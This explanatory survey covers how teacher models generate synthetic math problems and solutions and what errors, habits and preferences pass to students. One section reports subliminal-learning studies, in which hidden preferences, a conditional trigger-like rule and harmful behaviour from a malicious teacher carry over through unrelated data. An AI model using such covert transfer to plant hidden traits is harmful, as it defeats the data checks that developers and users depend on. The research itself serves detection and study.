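A reworded problem should have the same answer as the original, so a developer who knows that answer can use it to check the new version. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *MetaMath*, had GPT-3.5-Turbo reword training questions from GSM8K and MATH and then solve the new versions. They kept a rewording only if the new answer matched the original one. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 76.30% of the reworded questions correctly, compared with 80.74% of the originals. Some of that difference probably comes from rewordings that changed the problem. If every changed problem failed the check and the others were no harder than before, rewording would have changed the problem in about 5.5% of the questions.

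Rewording leaves the required reasoning unchanged, so Yu, Jiang and colleagues also turned questions around. They replaced one number with x, supplied the original answer and had the model find x. For the pencil problem, this gives:

> Maya buys x boxes of pencils. Each box holds 12 pencils. She gives 18 pencils to her class and has 30 pencils left. What is x?

The student now has to solve 12x − 18 = 30 instead of calculating forwards. The stored answer, 4, comes directly from the seed. In this version, the model must merge the old question and its answer into a statement, which is difficult when the question is complicated. Another version, FOBAR, leaves the original question unchanged and adds a sentence after it giving its answer. Both versions fail if the hidden number has no effect on the answer. For example, if the seed also mentioned that Maya is 11 years old and the program hid that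 number, nothing in the question would determine x. The answer check would usually remove such a question, because the model could find 11 only by guessing.

The finished dataset has 395,000 examples made from about 15,000 seeds: 155,000 additional solutions to the original questions, 130,000 rewordings and 110,000 backward questions. A student trained only on additional solutions soon stopped improving on GSM8K, while one that also had new questions kept improving as the data grew. Models trained on ordinary forward questions did much worse on backward ones, so the backward questions added a skill that those models lacked. But relying on known answers limits how far the teacher can rewrite a seed, because the seed's answer no longer applies once the teacher introduces new quantities or asks about something else.

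### Recombining topics and key points

Developers can also break seeds down into the knowledge needed to solve them and have the teacher write new problems from that knowledge. In *Key-Point-Driven Data Synthesis with its Enhancement on Mathematical Reasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 each seed with its solution. They had it list the topics, such as "Geometry - Circles", and the key points, which are the theorems or methods that the solution uses. GPT-4 named many topics more than once in slightly different words, and merging these left 119 topics for MATH and 34 for GSM8K.

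They did not combine topics completely at random, because unrelated topics tend to produce nonsensical questions. Instead, they counted how many seeds contain topics $i$ and $j$ together. If that number is $n_{ij}$, the pair gets the weight

$$M_{ij} = \log_{10}(n_{ij} + 1)$$

A pair that occurs together in 99 seeds has a weight of 2, and one that occurs in 9 has a weight of 1. Because of the logarithm, rarer combinations appear more often than they would if the weights followed the raw counts. A program draws the first topic with a probability proportional to the sum of its weights, and the second according to its weight with the first. If there is a third, the program multiplies each candidate's weight with the first topic by its weight with the second. The product is zero if the candidate never occurs with one of them, so the program can't choose it.

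For each chosen topic, GPT-4 receives a random seed problem and its key points. It then has to write an original problem that requires all the key points. If one seed were the pencil problem and the other were about percentages, the result might be:

> A school orders 15 packs of pens, with 20 pens in each pack. The shop adds 10% more pens for free. The school hands out 240 pens. How many pens are left?

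The answer is 90. Unlike the marker problem, this one requires a combination of steps that neither seed needed to have.

The typical failure is a generated problem whose parts don't fit together. To remove such problems, Huang, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 score every generated problem from 0 to 1 on whether it used all the key points and had no logical or factual errors. About 51% scored at least 0.85 and went on to the next stage, where GPT-4 answered each problem several times and the researchers compared the answers.

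Even their example of a high-quality problem is ill-posed. Someone with fewer than 130 books divides them among 15 classmates and has 3 left over, and the task is to find the sum of the digits of the number of books, written in base 8. The number could be 3, 18, 33 or any of six other values, and their digit sums differ, so the problem has no single answer. A neighbouring example of a poor problem, about gold coins, at least specifies the largest possible number, though its other conditions make little sense. GPT-4's score can therefore miss the kind of error that the filter is supposed to remove.

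### Difficulty hiking

In *SAND-Math*, Manem, Brahma and colleagues (2025) aim for larger jumps in difficulty. They argue that methods based on GSM8K and MATH are poor at producing problems harder than their seeds. They therefore start without human seeds and have DeepSeek-R1 write olympiad-style problems from the names of mathematical fields. These problems then seed a second step, called difficulty hiking.

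The teacher receives a problem with its solution and current difficulty rating, along with an advanced theorem from the same field and a concept that a program picks at random from any field. The prompt requires a new problem whose solution depends on both the theorem and the concept. The problem must not name the theorem, its solution must take at least two or three non-obvious steps, and the final answer must be a single integer.

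One round raised the mean rated difficulty of a sample from 5.02 to 5.98 on a scale of 1 to 10. The share of problems rated 6 or higher rose from 47.2% to 76.8%. A Llama model assigned the ratings by comparing each problem with reference problems of known difficulty.

Manem and colleagues fine-tuned a student model, Qwen2.5-32B, on LIMO's 817 human-curated problems and added 1,500 of their own. The student scored 44.5% on AIME 2025 with LIMO alone, 46.38% with the ordinary generated problems added, and 49.23% with the hiked ones. The 2.85-point gain from hiking is equivalent to less than one AIME problem, although each score is averaged over 16 attempts per problem. The average over four benchmarks also rose, from 72.94 to 74.39. Harder problems usually have longer solutions, so the student may have benefited partly from training on more reasoning text.

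The comparison with older datasets is less informative. Adding 500 SAND-Math problems to LIMO gave an average of 73.32, while adding 500 MetaMath problems gave 45.23, far below the 71.50 from LIMO alone. Manem and colleagues attribute such differences to difficulty. But the MetaMath solutions were written by GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much weaker reasoner than the DeepSeek-R1 model used for SAND-Math, so poor solutions could have hurt the student as much as easy problems did.

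The teacher also often makes only one of the requested changes. One seed describes a bag of red and blue balls and asks how many balls it holds, given that two draws with replacement have a 1/4 chance of both being red and a 3/4 chance of including at least one red. This seed is already ill-posed, since any bag in which half the balls are red fits. The teacher's new version keeps almost nothing of the seed except the two colours. It asks how long a run of consecutive whole numbers must be before every colouring in red and blue contains four evenly spaced numbers of one colour. This is a good question, but its answer, 35, is well known, so a model can recall it without reasoning.

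Another hiked problem shows that a problem can get a high rating when it only looks difficult. The seed is about two trigonometric equations, and the additions are a theorem about functions that satisfy $f(x+y) = f(x) + f(y)$ and a concept from game theory. In the new problem, a player may move from the number $n$ to a smaller number $m$ only if $f(m) = f(n) - 1$. The problem also requires that $f(2\theta) = 2f(\theta) + f(\sin^2\theta)$ for every angle $\theta$. Since $f(2\theta)$ already equals $2f(\theta)$, $f(\sin^2\theta)$ must always be zero. This makes $f$ zero everywhere, so no player can ever move, and the answer is the number of starting positions, 2,025. The rating rose from 2 to 7, although the problem takes only a few lines to solve.

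### Taking a hard seed apart and rebuilding it

Lu, Kumar and colleagues designed *MagicBeanStalk* to keep the reasoning of a hard seed while changing the problem. The method has a downward phase, which takes the seed apart, and an upward phase, which builds the new problem.

The downward phase starts with a correct solution to the seed. The teacher identifies the skills that the solution requires and writes two or three easier, self-contained subproblems that teach them, each with its own solution. A student model then attempts the seed again with these worked subproblems in its prompt. If no student improves, the teacher tries a different breakdown, up to a fixed number of retries. If a student does improve, the teacher breaks down each subproblem in the same way, to a depth of three levels. In one set of 22 breakdowns that the teacher had verified as correct, only 6 helped a student.

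In the upward phase, the teacher writes harder variants of the smallest subproblems. Lu, Kumar and colleagues found that they had to ask explicitly for harder variants, because the teacher otherwise tended to write easy paraphrases. The teacher then combines the new subproblems into larger problems, level by level up to the top of the tree, using the original problem and its parts as a pattern for how the new subproblems should depend on one another. At each level, a program discards problems that the weakest student solves too often. At the end, it keeps only the finished problems that GPT-OSS 120B can solve within the token limit but does not solve every time.

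The researchers compared *MagicBeanStalk* with direct variation, in which a teacher sees the seed with its solution and writes new problems that test the same skills. The direct variation prompt already required a novel problem, not a simple rewrite. Both methods started from the same 2,195 seeds, which included problems that GPT-OSS 120B sometimes solved and problems that it never solved. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train separate copies of that model on about the same number of problems, then tested them on AIME 2024 and 2025 and two rounds of the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. The average scores were 65.3 after training on the seeds alone, 63.9 with direct variation and 69.2 with *MagicBeanStalk*.

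The untrained model averaged about 56 on these four contests in the main evaluation, so training on the direct variations did help. The 1.4-point difference from the seeds is too small to show that the variations were worse. A larger run gave similar results on eight benchmarks. Direct variation scored 66.8, a well-filtered selection of existing problems scored 67.0, and *MagicBeanStalk* scored 69.8.

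A study with GPT-5.6 as the judge suggests why. The model scored 300 mathematics problems from each method, without being told which method had produced them. It gave each problem one score from 1 to 5 for preserving the seed's essential reasoning and another for novelty. A problem that mainly changed names or numbers got a 2 for novelty. Only 3.0% of the direct variations scored at least 4 on both scales, compared with 19.7% of the *MagicBeanStalk* problems. Direct variation usually kept recognizable techniques but often put them in a shallow copy of the seed, as in the marker problem. The structured method reduces this failure but does not remove it, since about four in five of its problems still scored below 4 on at least one scale.

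*MagicBeanStalk* also uses far more tokens per problem. Lu, Kumar and colleagues therefore ran another test on 64 seeds, in which direct variation could keep generating problems until it had used at least as many tokens as *MagicBeanStalk*, roughly 220,000 per seed. The table shows the number of seeds with at least one suitable problem for each condition. In this test, a score of 3 was enough for reasoning and for novelty.

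| Method | Problems generated | Keeps the reasoning | Novel | Mixed results for the student | All three in one problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct variation, one try | 64 | 48 | 17 | 32 | 3 |
| Direct variation, equal budget | 387 | 61 | 29 | 56 | 13 |
| *MagicBeanStalk* | 64 | 52 | 45 | 48 | 28 |

Extra tries helped direct variation a great deal, and it overtook *MagicBeanStalk* on preserving the reasoning and on suitable difficulty, but it still produced fully suitable problems for fewer than half as many seeds. The researchers do not report training a student on the problems from the equal-budget test, so it is unclear how much of the 5.3-point training advantage would remain if both methods had equal budgets.

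Composing a problem from several parts can also produce wrong answers. When three frontier models checked 150 of the finished mathematics problems, all three rejected the stored answer or the problem itself for 8.0% of them. Some of these may be sound problems that were too hard for the checkers.

### Training the problem writer

In all these methods, the teacher stays the same, and developers improve its output by changing the prompt or discarding problems. Newer methods also train the problem writer. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) rewards the writer for problems that are difficult for the current solver, but only if a verifier accepts them. Without that condition, the writer could earn rewards for impossible problems, since the solver would fail those too.

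*SynCo* (2026) trains the writer and the solver together and makes the same requirement gradual. The main part of the writer's reward is

$$r = G(q)\,G(s)\,T(\mu), \qquad G(v) = \min\left(\max\left(\frac{v-0.5}{0.5},\,0\right),\,1\right)$$

$q$ is a score for the quality of the problem, which covers whether it is well-posed and whether it repeats recent ones. $s$ is a score for the reliability of its answer, and $T(\mu)$ measures how much the current solver can learn from the problem. If both scores are 0.75, each factor $G$ is 0.5, and the writer receives a quarter of $T(\mu)$. If either score is 0.5 or lower, this part of the reward is zero, even if the problem has exactly the right difficulty.

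## Teacher solutions and the errors they pass to the student

A new problem needs a solution before it can become training data. The teacher can write the problem and solution together, or a teacher can solve the finished problem separately. Writing both together saves computing time, but the solution may rely on a condition missing from the written problem. A teacher solving it separately has only the written problem to work from, as the student will.

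*Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter, 2026) describes how developers usually get solutions to existing problems. They have the finished teacher write new solutions, keep the correct ones and fine-tune the student on them. They discard the attempts that the teacher made during its own reinforcement learning. For one open model, OLMo 3 32B Think, generating such attempts took 87% of the energy used in the post-training that the paper examined. Fine-tuning a student on the saved correct attempts worked less well than using fresh solutions, probably because many of those attempts came from earlier, weaker versions of the teacher.

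Choosing among the saved attempts largely solved this problem. Tiwari and colleagues first fine-tuned the student on problems the teacher had solved on every attempt. They then used the problems with mixed results to train the student to prefer a correct attempt to an incorrect one. This method matched fresh sampling on average and required no new text from the teacher.

### One solution per problem or many

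Guha and colleagues compared one, four and sixteen solutions per question while holding the dataset at 31,600 examples, so the version with sixteen solutions had only about 2,000 questions. For science questions with exact duplicates removed, the student's average over all eight benchmarks was 35.0 with one solution per question, 35.8 with four and 36.2 with sixteen. These differences are close to the noise, but they suggest that extra solutions can replace most of the questions without lowering the student's average much. The final OpenThoughts dataset has sixteen solutions per question, so its 1.2 million examples cover at most about 75,000 different questions.

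Toshniwal, Du and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMathInstruct-2*, found a much larger benefit from more questions. At a fixed dataset size, increasing the number of different questions from 1,000 to 6,500 raised the student's score on held-out MATH problems by 10.5 points. Both results could be right if variety helps a lot up to a few thousand questions and the benefit then levels off. The solutions also differed in length, with those in *OpenMathInstruct-2* a few hundred tokens long and those from reasoning models often thousands.

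### Choosing the teacher

A model's own test scores are an unreliable guide to how well it teaches. Guha and colleagues had three models solve mathematics questions and trained a separate copy of the same student on each model's solutions. The students' average scores were:

| Teacher | Mathematics | Programming | Science | All eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 71.6 | 10.9 | 53.2 | 44.2 |
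| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.8 | 14.9 | 46.7 | 41.6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 49.0 | 7.1 | 38.2 | 30.6 |

DeepSeek-R1 beats QwQ-32B by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and by 23 on JEEBench, the two tests behind the science column. Yet its student scored 6.5 points lower on them than QwQ-32B's student. When the training questions were about programming, QwQ-32B's student again scored higher overall, 44.2 against 42.3, although DeepSeek-R1's student was slightly ahead in science.

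One possible reason is that QwQ-32B and the student both belong to the Qwen family, which may make QwQ-32B's text easier for the student to imitate. Tiwari and colleagues cite earlier work in which students learned more from solutions to which they already assigned a high probability. In their own data, the teacher's most likely solution matched the student's most often when both came from the same family. Guha and colleagues compared teachers using only one student, so their results can't show whether DeepSeek-R1 would be the better teacher for a student from another family.

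A teacher's strength matters more when the gap between teachers is large. Toshniwal and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B either on its own solutions or on those of the 405-billion-parameter version, with the same questions and the same number of solutions per question. It scored 30.1% with its own solutions and 37.9% with the larger model's. They had kept only solutions that reached the known answer, so wrong final answers can't explain the difference. Their preliminary analysis suggests that the smaller model more often reached the right answer through incorrect reasoning.

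The layout of the teacher's solutions also affects the student's accuracy. Llama's usual style, with a heading for each step, averaged 331 tokens per solution, and a plainer style averaged 237. Students trained on the longer style scored 40.6%, compared with 44.5% for the shorter one. Even with examples of the plainer style in the prompt, the teacher wrote 57% of its solutions in its usual style. That share fell to 0.1% when Toshniwal and colleagues removed the special markers that normally frame a chat.

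Formatting may also explain most of the benefit reported for a more elaborate method. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Rationale Distillation via Reasoning Space Compression*, suspected that students learn less when a teacher solves similar problems in different ways, so they gave GPT-5.1 a small bank of reusable solution plans to choose from. A Llama student trained on the resulting solutions scored 48.8% on MATH, compared with 41.6% after training on ordinary step-by-step solutions. But the student scored 48.9% when they kept the prompt and output format and left out the plans. On AQUA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, the student scored 67.5% with the plans, 64.0% with ordinary solutions and 66.5% with the format alone, so the plans may have helped a little there.

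### Five kinds of inherited error

The teacher's solutions can contain at least five kinds of error, and comparing the final answers of several samples can reveal only some of them:

- A teacher may give a confident answer to an ill-posed problem. In GPT-4's problem about sharing out books, nine different numbers of books fit the conditions, and the task is to add up the digits of the number in base 8. A solver that picks 3 books gets 3. One that picks 123 books, which is 173 in base 8, gets 1 + 7 + 3 = 11. Comparing answers reveals the fault only if the samples make different choices.
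- The problem may be sound and the final answer wrong. In the simple pencil problem, a teacher might add the 18 pencils that Maya gives away and answer 66 instead of 30. A comparison catches slips that vary between samples, but repeated samples sometimes share the same wrong answer.
- Faulty reasoning can reach a right answer. Cancelling the two sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but the same step turns 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3. The final answers match, so comparing them can't reveal the error.
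- A teacher may hold a factual misconception, for example that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun. It will tend to choose the same wrong option in every sample. A second teacher that knows better would disagree, but one that learned the same misconception would not.
- The text may carry a habit or preference unrelated to the task, such as a stock phrase or a favourite animal. This need not change the answer to the training problem at all, so a comparison has nothing to detect.

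### How often teachers make these errors

Yang, Wang and colleagues kept all of GPT-5.1's solutions, right or wrong, and compared their final answers with the known ones:

| Dataset | Type of question | Solutions | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2ARC | School science, multiple choice | 6,230 | 1.6% |
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics | 7,473 | 5.0% |
| AQUA | Mathematics, multiple choice | 10,000 | 11.7% |
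| StrategyQA | General knowledge, true or false | 2,061 | 19.3% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 10,000 | 25.2% |

The figure for MATH probably overstates the teacher's mistakes, because the prompts asked for a purely numerical answer and many MATH answers are expressions or intervals. Faulty answer keys may also account for some of the apparent errors in every dataset. However, people wrote and solved the questions in these datasets. A teacher's error rate could be higher on generated problems, which may be ill-posed, and it is harder to measure because those problems have no independent answer key.

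Comparing answers is also difficult on StrategyQA because each question has only two possible answers. Any two wrong answers to the same question must therefore match, whereas wrong answers to a numerical problem can differ.

Faulty reasoning behind correct answers is harder to count because someone has to judge the steps. Toshniwal and colleagues had models look for it in 128,000 solutions by the 405-billion-parameter Llama, all with correct final answers. The models flagged 6% to 12% of the solutions, depending on the method. The researchers read 20 of the flagged solutions and found that about 60% had faulty reasoning. This suggests that at least 4% to 7% of all the solutions did, since the checks will have missed some cases, but a sample of 20 allows only a rough estimate.

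These figures describe the training data. They do not show how many of the errors a student goes on to repeat.

### A phrase copied from the teacher

In *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) traced one habit from the teacher's text to the student's answers. They gave the teacher, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, 18,388 patient histories with the correct diagnoses, and had it write reasoning that led from each history to its diagnosis. A 1.5-billion-parameter student then learned to produce both the reasoning and the diagnosis from the history alone.

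The teacher was given the correct diagnosis and prompted not to reveal it until the end, but it often wrote in its reasoning that it had been given one. In a case of muscle weakness, it wrote "I think the ground truth is Nemaline myopathy" before giving that diagnosis. The student learned to use the same phrase, but it isn't given the correct diagnosis, so it has to guess which disease to name.

Singh and colleagues tested the student on 2,000 new cases. It wrote such a phrase in 33.9% of them, and 89.1% of those phrases named the wrong disease. When the phrase was wrong, the student copied the disease into its final diagnosis 74.5% of the time. It therefore copied a wrong disease into the diagnosis in about 22% of all cases (the product of the three rates).

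The student was right in 20.5% of cases without the phrase and in 2.65% of cases where the phrase named the wrong disease. The phrase caused only part of this gap, because the cases with wrong phrases were also harder. A second student, trained on the same reasoning with the phrases deleted, did about 8 points better on those cases but was still far below 20.5%. Across all 2,000 cases, deleting the phrases raised accuracy from 17.2% to 19.6%.

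An agreement filter would have helped little here. The teacher was working towards a diagnosis it already had, so nearly all repeated solutions would have ended with the same correct answer. The same could happen whenever a teacher writes a solution with access to the answer, including when it writes the problem and solution together. The researchers removed the phrase almost completely with a simple text search, but only because they knew what to look for.

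### Preferences that pass through unrelated text

With some inherited traits, there may be no phrase to find. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student can acquire a teacher's preference from data that never mentions it, and called this subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both teacher and student:

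1. Instruct the teacher to love a particular animal, such as cats.
2. Give it short lists of random numbers and have it add up to ten more.
3. Discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the required format.
4. Fine-tune the student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about the animal.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal, in 50 different wordings.

Feng and colleagues trained a student on 25,800 lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. The student answered "cat" 87% of the time when they used rank-1 low-rank adaptation (LoRA) and 3% of the time when they trained all the weights. Each figure is the highest across the learning rates they tried. LoRA is a common method that reduces computation by leaving the original weights fixed and learning a small correction to each weight matrix. The rank is the number of independent directions the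 correction can use.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it was weak at both low and high ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues showed that the weakness at low ranks came from using one learning rate for every rank. They also got strong transfer when they trained all the weights on 500,000 different lists. Repeating a small set of lists many times did not produce the same strong transfer.

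Another of Nief's objections has stronger support. In one test with a preference for wolves, the student chose the wolf in 50.4% of answers when it had the same system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) as in training. Without a system prompt, it chose the wolf in 12.9% of answers, close to the untrained model's 8.9%. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, also found that a preference set by a prompt transferred meaningfully in only one of four models.

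When the effect does occur, more data tends to strengthen it. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested preferences for 16 animals. With 1,000 examples, preference for the teacher's animal had grown more than preference for any alternative in only 2 of the 16 students, and a tiger-loving teacher might produce a student that leaned towards lions. With 40,000 examples, the teacher's animal had gained the most in 14 of the 16. A developer who tests a small sample of the data could therefore miss a preference that appears after training on all of it.

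The trait can also be harmful. Dong and colleagues trained a student on 40,000 examples from a malicious teacher that were unrelated to the malicious behaviour. Language models judged 33.7% of the student's replies unsafe, compared with 2.0% for a control.

#### Does the student need the same base model?

Cloud and colleagues found that the preference passed between models derived from the same base model, but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. A simplified calculation shows why a shared starting point helps. Suppose that teacher and student start with the same parameters, and that a new trait shifts the teacher's parameters by a small amount $\Delta$. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs respond to changes in the parameters. A training step that reduces the squared difference between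 the outputs moves the student by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The overlap between this move and the teacher's shift is

$$\Delta \cdot (\eta J^{\top}J\Delta) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's shift, and usually moves the student partly towards it, even if the input is unrelated to the trait. If the two models start from different parameters, each has its own $J$, and the result no longer follows. The calculation doesn't show how large the effect will be after many steps on sampled text. It also assumes that the trait is in the teacher's parameters, so it applies only by analogy to a teacher whose trait comes from a prompt.

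Later experiments found weak transfer between different models as well. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used Pythia, a family of small open models with versions that differ in their starting weights or in the order of their training data. When the teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did, and the median increase among those students was 35.3 percentage points. When both the starting weights and the data order differed, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. Some of the strongest transfer between different models came only after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

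A shared base model therefore makes transfer through number lists much stronger, though it is not strictly necessary. Teacher and student share a base when developers train a model on the output of another version of itself. Transfer through ordinary prose depends less on a shared base. Feng and colleagues describe cases in which preferences passed between different models through answers to everyday instructions, even after filtering to remove any reference to the preference. Follow-up work traced this to faint hints that people and language models could often find in the text.

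#### Skills and conditional behaviour

Several of the original researchers have since shown that skills, as well as simple preferences, can pass in this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions, and removed anything that mentioned counting letters or spelling. Training on the remaining answers raised the letter-counting score of a student with the same base model from 27.3% to 59.8%. A control student, trained on the untaught model's answers to the same instructions, scored 26.6%.

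A hidden rule also passed from teacher to student through number lists. The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. After training, the student did so for 23.5% of such prompts, but never for prompts with men's names. This student learned from the teacher's next-token probabilities, which ordinary teacher-generated datasets do not contain. The letter-counting student learned from text alone, so that result applies more directly to those datasets.

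### When a student can exceed its teacher

A student fine-tuned on a teacher's text usually, but not always, scores lower than the teacher. In the comparison by Yang, Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.1 answered 88.3% of the AQUA training questions correctly, and the two students that learned from its solutions scored 67.5% and 74.8% on the test questions. Both students also scored lower than GPT-5.1 on the other four datasets.

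A student can outperform its teacher when its training data includes information the teacher lacks. The filtered student in the rare-disease study was right in 19.6% of cases, compared with 15.5% for its much larger teacher. Both had only the patient history during the test, but the student had trained on thousands of correct diagnoses from published case reports. The researchers did not compare it with a student trained on the diagnoses alone, so it is unclear how much the teacher's reasoning contributed. Without the filter, the student's advantage was not statistically significant. Developers also add outside information when they discard solutions that fail a software test or contradict a known answer.

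A student can also improve on a teacher whose mistakes are spread over several wrong answers. Suppose the teacher answers a certain kind of question correctly 60% of the time and gives each of four wrong answers 10% of the time. A student that learns these probabilities exactly will also be right 60% of the time if it samples its answers, but it will be right every time if it always gives its most likely answer. Scattered errors in the training data may do little harm for the same reason. Toshniwal and colleagues found that including up to 20% bad solutions did little harm to a student.

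A 2022 experiment that trained PaLM-540B on its own majority answers is evidence that such gains are possible without outside answers. Both GSM8K scores in that experiment came from voting at test time, so the student did better than its teacher's vote, not just its teacher's individual solutions.

Reinforcement learning loosens the limit further, because a student that writes its own solutions can discover a method that the teacher never used.

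All of this depends on the teacher's most common answer being right. If the teacher in the example gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a student that always chose its most likely answer would be wrong every time, and would do worse than a teacher that was sometimes right.

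## How generated data becomes narrower than its source

A generated dataset can contain a hundred times as many problems as its seed set and still cover fewer kinds of problem. This can happen because the teacher favours its most typical outputs, because many problems are generated from a few seeds, or because models are trained on earlier models' output over several generations. The remedy depends on the cause, because a better prompt can't supply missing seeds, and a teacher that repeats the same ideas will still do so when given more seeds.

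### Two ways to measure variety

Developers often measure variety by the distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers that they also use to find reworded test questions. A program compares two embeddings, $u$ and $v$, by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Similar texts usually score close to 1 and unrelated texts close to 0, so a low average over all pairs suggests a varied dataset. The average takes little compute, but the score combines similarity in topic, wording and idea.

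Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured how much similarity between models' responses comes from the prompt alone, using open-ended prompts such as "Write a metaphor involving time". Responses to different prompts had a median similarity of about 0.11. Responses to the same prompt had a median of 0.70 to 0.72, even when they expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. A set of word problems may therefore look uniform only because they are all word problems. Embeddings can also make problems look more varied than they are. The pencil and marker problems require the same calculation, but their different names, objects and numbers move their embeddings apart.

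The alternative is to count distinct solution methods. A person or a model labels the method that each problem requires, and the shares $p_i$ of the methods give an effective number:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

Three equally common methods give 3. If one method accounts for 80% of the problems and two others for 10% each, the result is about 1.9.

This count misses differences within a method, so an easy exercise and an olympiad problem that use the same theorem count as the same. It also depends on the labelling rules. When Schaeffer and colleagues labelled what 750 metaphors compared time to, the effective number was 6.23. It fell to 1.86 when they left out responses that listed several metaphors. Finding the groups automatically by clustering the embeddings is no more objective. Across twelve topics, Schaeffer and colleagues' clustering methods found from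 4 to 52 groups per topic. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* reports no clear clusters in generated grade-school problems.

### Why teachers favour typical outputs

Developers train most chat models on human judgments of which response is better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people prefer familiar text and that models learn this preference along with everything else. Apart from some noise, they treat the learned reward for a response $y$ as the sum of two parts:

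$$R(y) = h(y) + \alpha \ln p_0(y)$$

Here $h(y)$ is the real usefulness of the response, $p_0(y)$ is its probability under the model before preference training, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias towards typical text. To estimate $\alpha$, they took 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had scored as equally correct, and tested whether the raters found the more typical one more helpful. Their estimates were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Some of this preference for typical text may reflect real quality, because familiar wording can be easier to follow without being more correct.

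Preference training also penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, with a strength $\beta$. Under both pressures, the best model gives each response a probability proportional to the following product, where $\gamma$ stands for $1 + \alpha/\beta$:

$$p_0(y)^{\gamma}\; e^{h(y)/\beta}$$

Among equally useful responses, the second factor is the same, so training raises each probability to the power $\gamma$. Suppose a teacher could write three equally useful problems, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If $\gamma$ is 3 (for example, when $\alpha$ is 0.57 and $\beta$ is about 0.29), the probabilities become 78%, 17% and 5%. The teacher now writes the third problem a quarter as often, even though training has taught it nothing false about the problems.

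Preference data is probably not the only cause. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that chat markers, like those Toshniwal and colleagues removed from Llama's prompts, also narrow a model's responses, even at high temperatures. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are instead more varied than the text they should match, depending on the model and dataset, and that fine-tuning can correct both too little and too much variety.

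#### How similar the outputs are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests and sampled 50 responses to each. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between responses from the same model was above 0.8. Responses from different models were also similar, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. A developer who uses several teachers may therefore gain less variety than expected.

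These numbers overstate the sameness, because responses with different ideas already score about 0.7. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs of responses to the same prompt exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some convergence remains. By their labels, 80.5% of the 750 metaphors from 15 models compared time to a river. People have used that metaphor since antiquity, and neither study has a human baseline, so it is unclear whether the models are narrower than human writers.

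Both studies used open-ended requests, which have no single correct answer. In reasoning tasks, repeated attempts may all use the same approach. *PRISM* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning stalls when a student's attempts become variants of one solution, because the rewards then carry little new information. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) makes the similar point that repeated sampling helps with mathematical proofs only if the samples explore different lines of reasoning.

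### Prompts that widen the output

When a developer asks for one problem at a time in separate conversations, the teacher tends to produce the same typical problem each time. If it writes several problems in one response, the earlier ones are in its context, so it can avoid repeating them. In verbalized sampling, the developer asks for several responses and a probability for each.

Zhang and colleagues compared such prompts by having GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write 1,000 competition mathematics questions per prompt. Qwen3-32B solved them all, and the researchers fine-tuned three small students on each set. The table gives the average score on three mathematics benchmarks:

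| How the teacher wrote the questions | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training on generated questions | 32.8 |
| One per conversation | 30.6 |
| One per conversation, after step-by-step reasoning | 33.7 |
| One at a time in a continuing conversation | 33.2 |
| Five in a list | 34.3 |
| Five with probabilities | 36.1 |
| Five with probabilities, after step-by-step reasoning | 36.9 |
| Five at a time with confidence values, in a continuing conversation | 37.5 |

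Student models trained on questions from the simplest prompt performed worse than with no training. Asking for a list instead added 3.7 points, and asking for probabilities as well added another 1.8. Greater variety probably explains the gains, but the prompts may also have changed the difficulty of the questions.

The evidence for requesting lists is stronger than the evidence for requesting probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with asking for all possible answers to questions that have many. After 100 answers from GPT-4o, the request for all answers had covered 92.8% of the possibilities, and a version with probabilities had covered 87.2%. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%, respectively.

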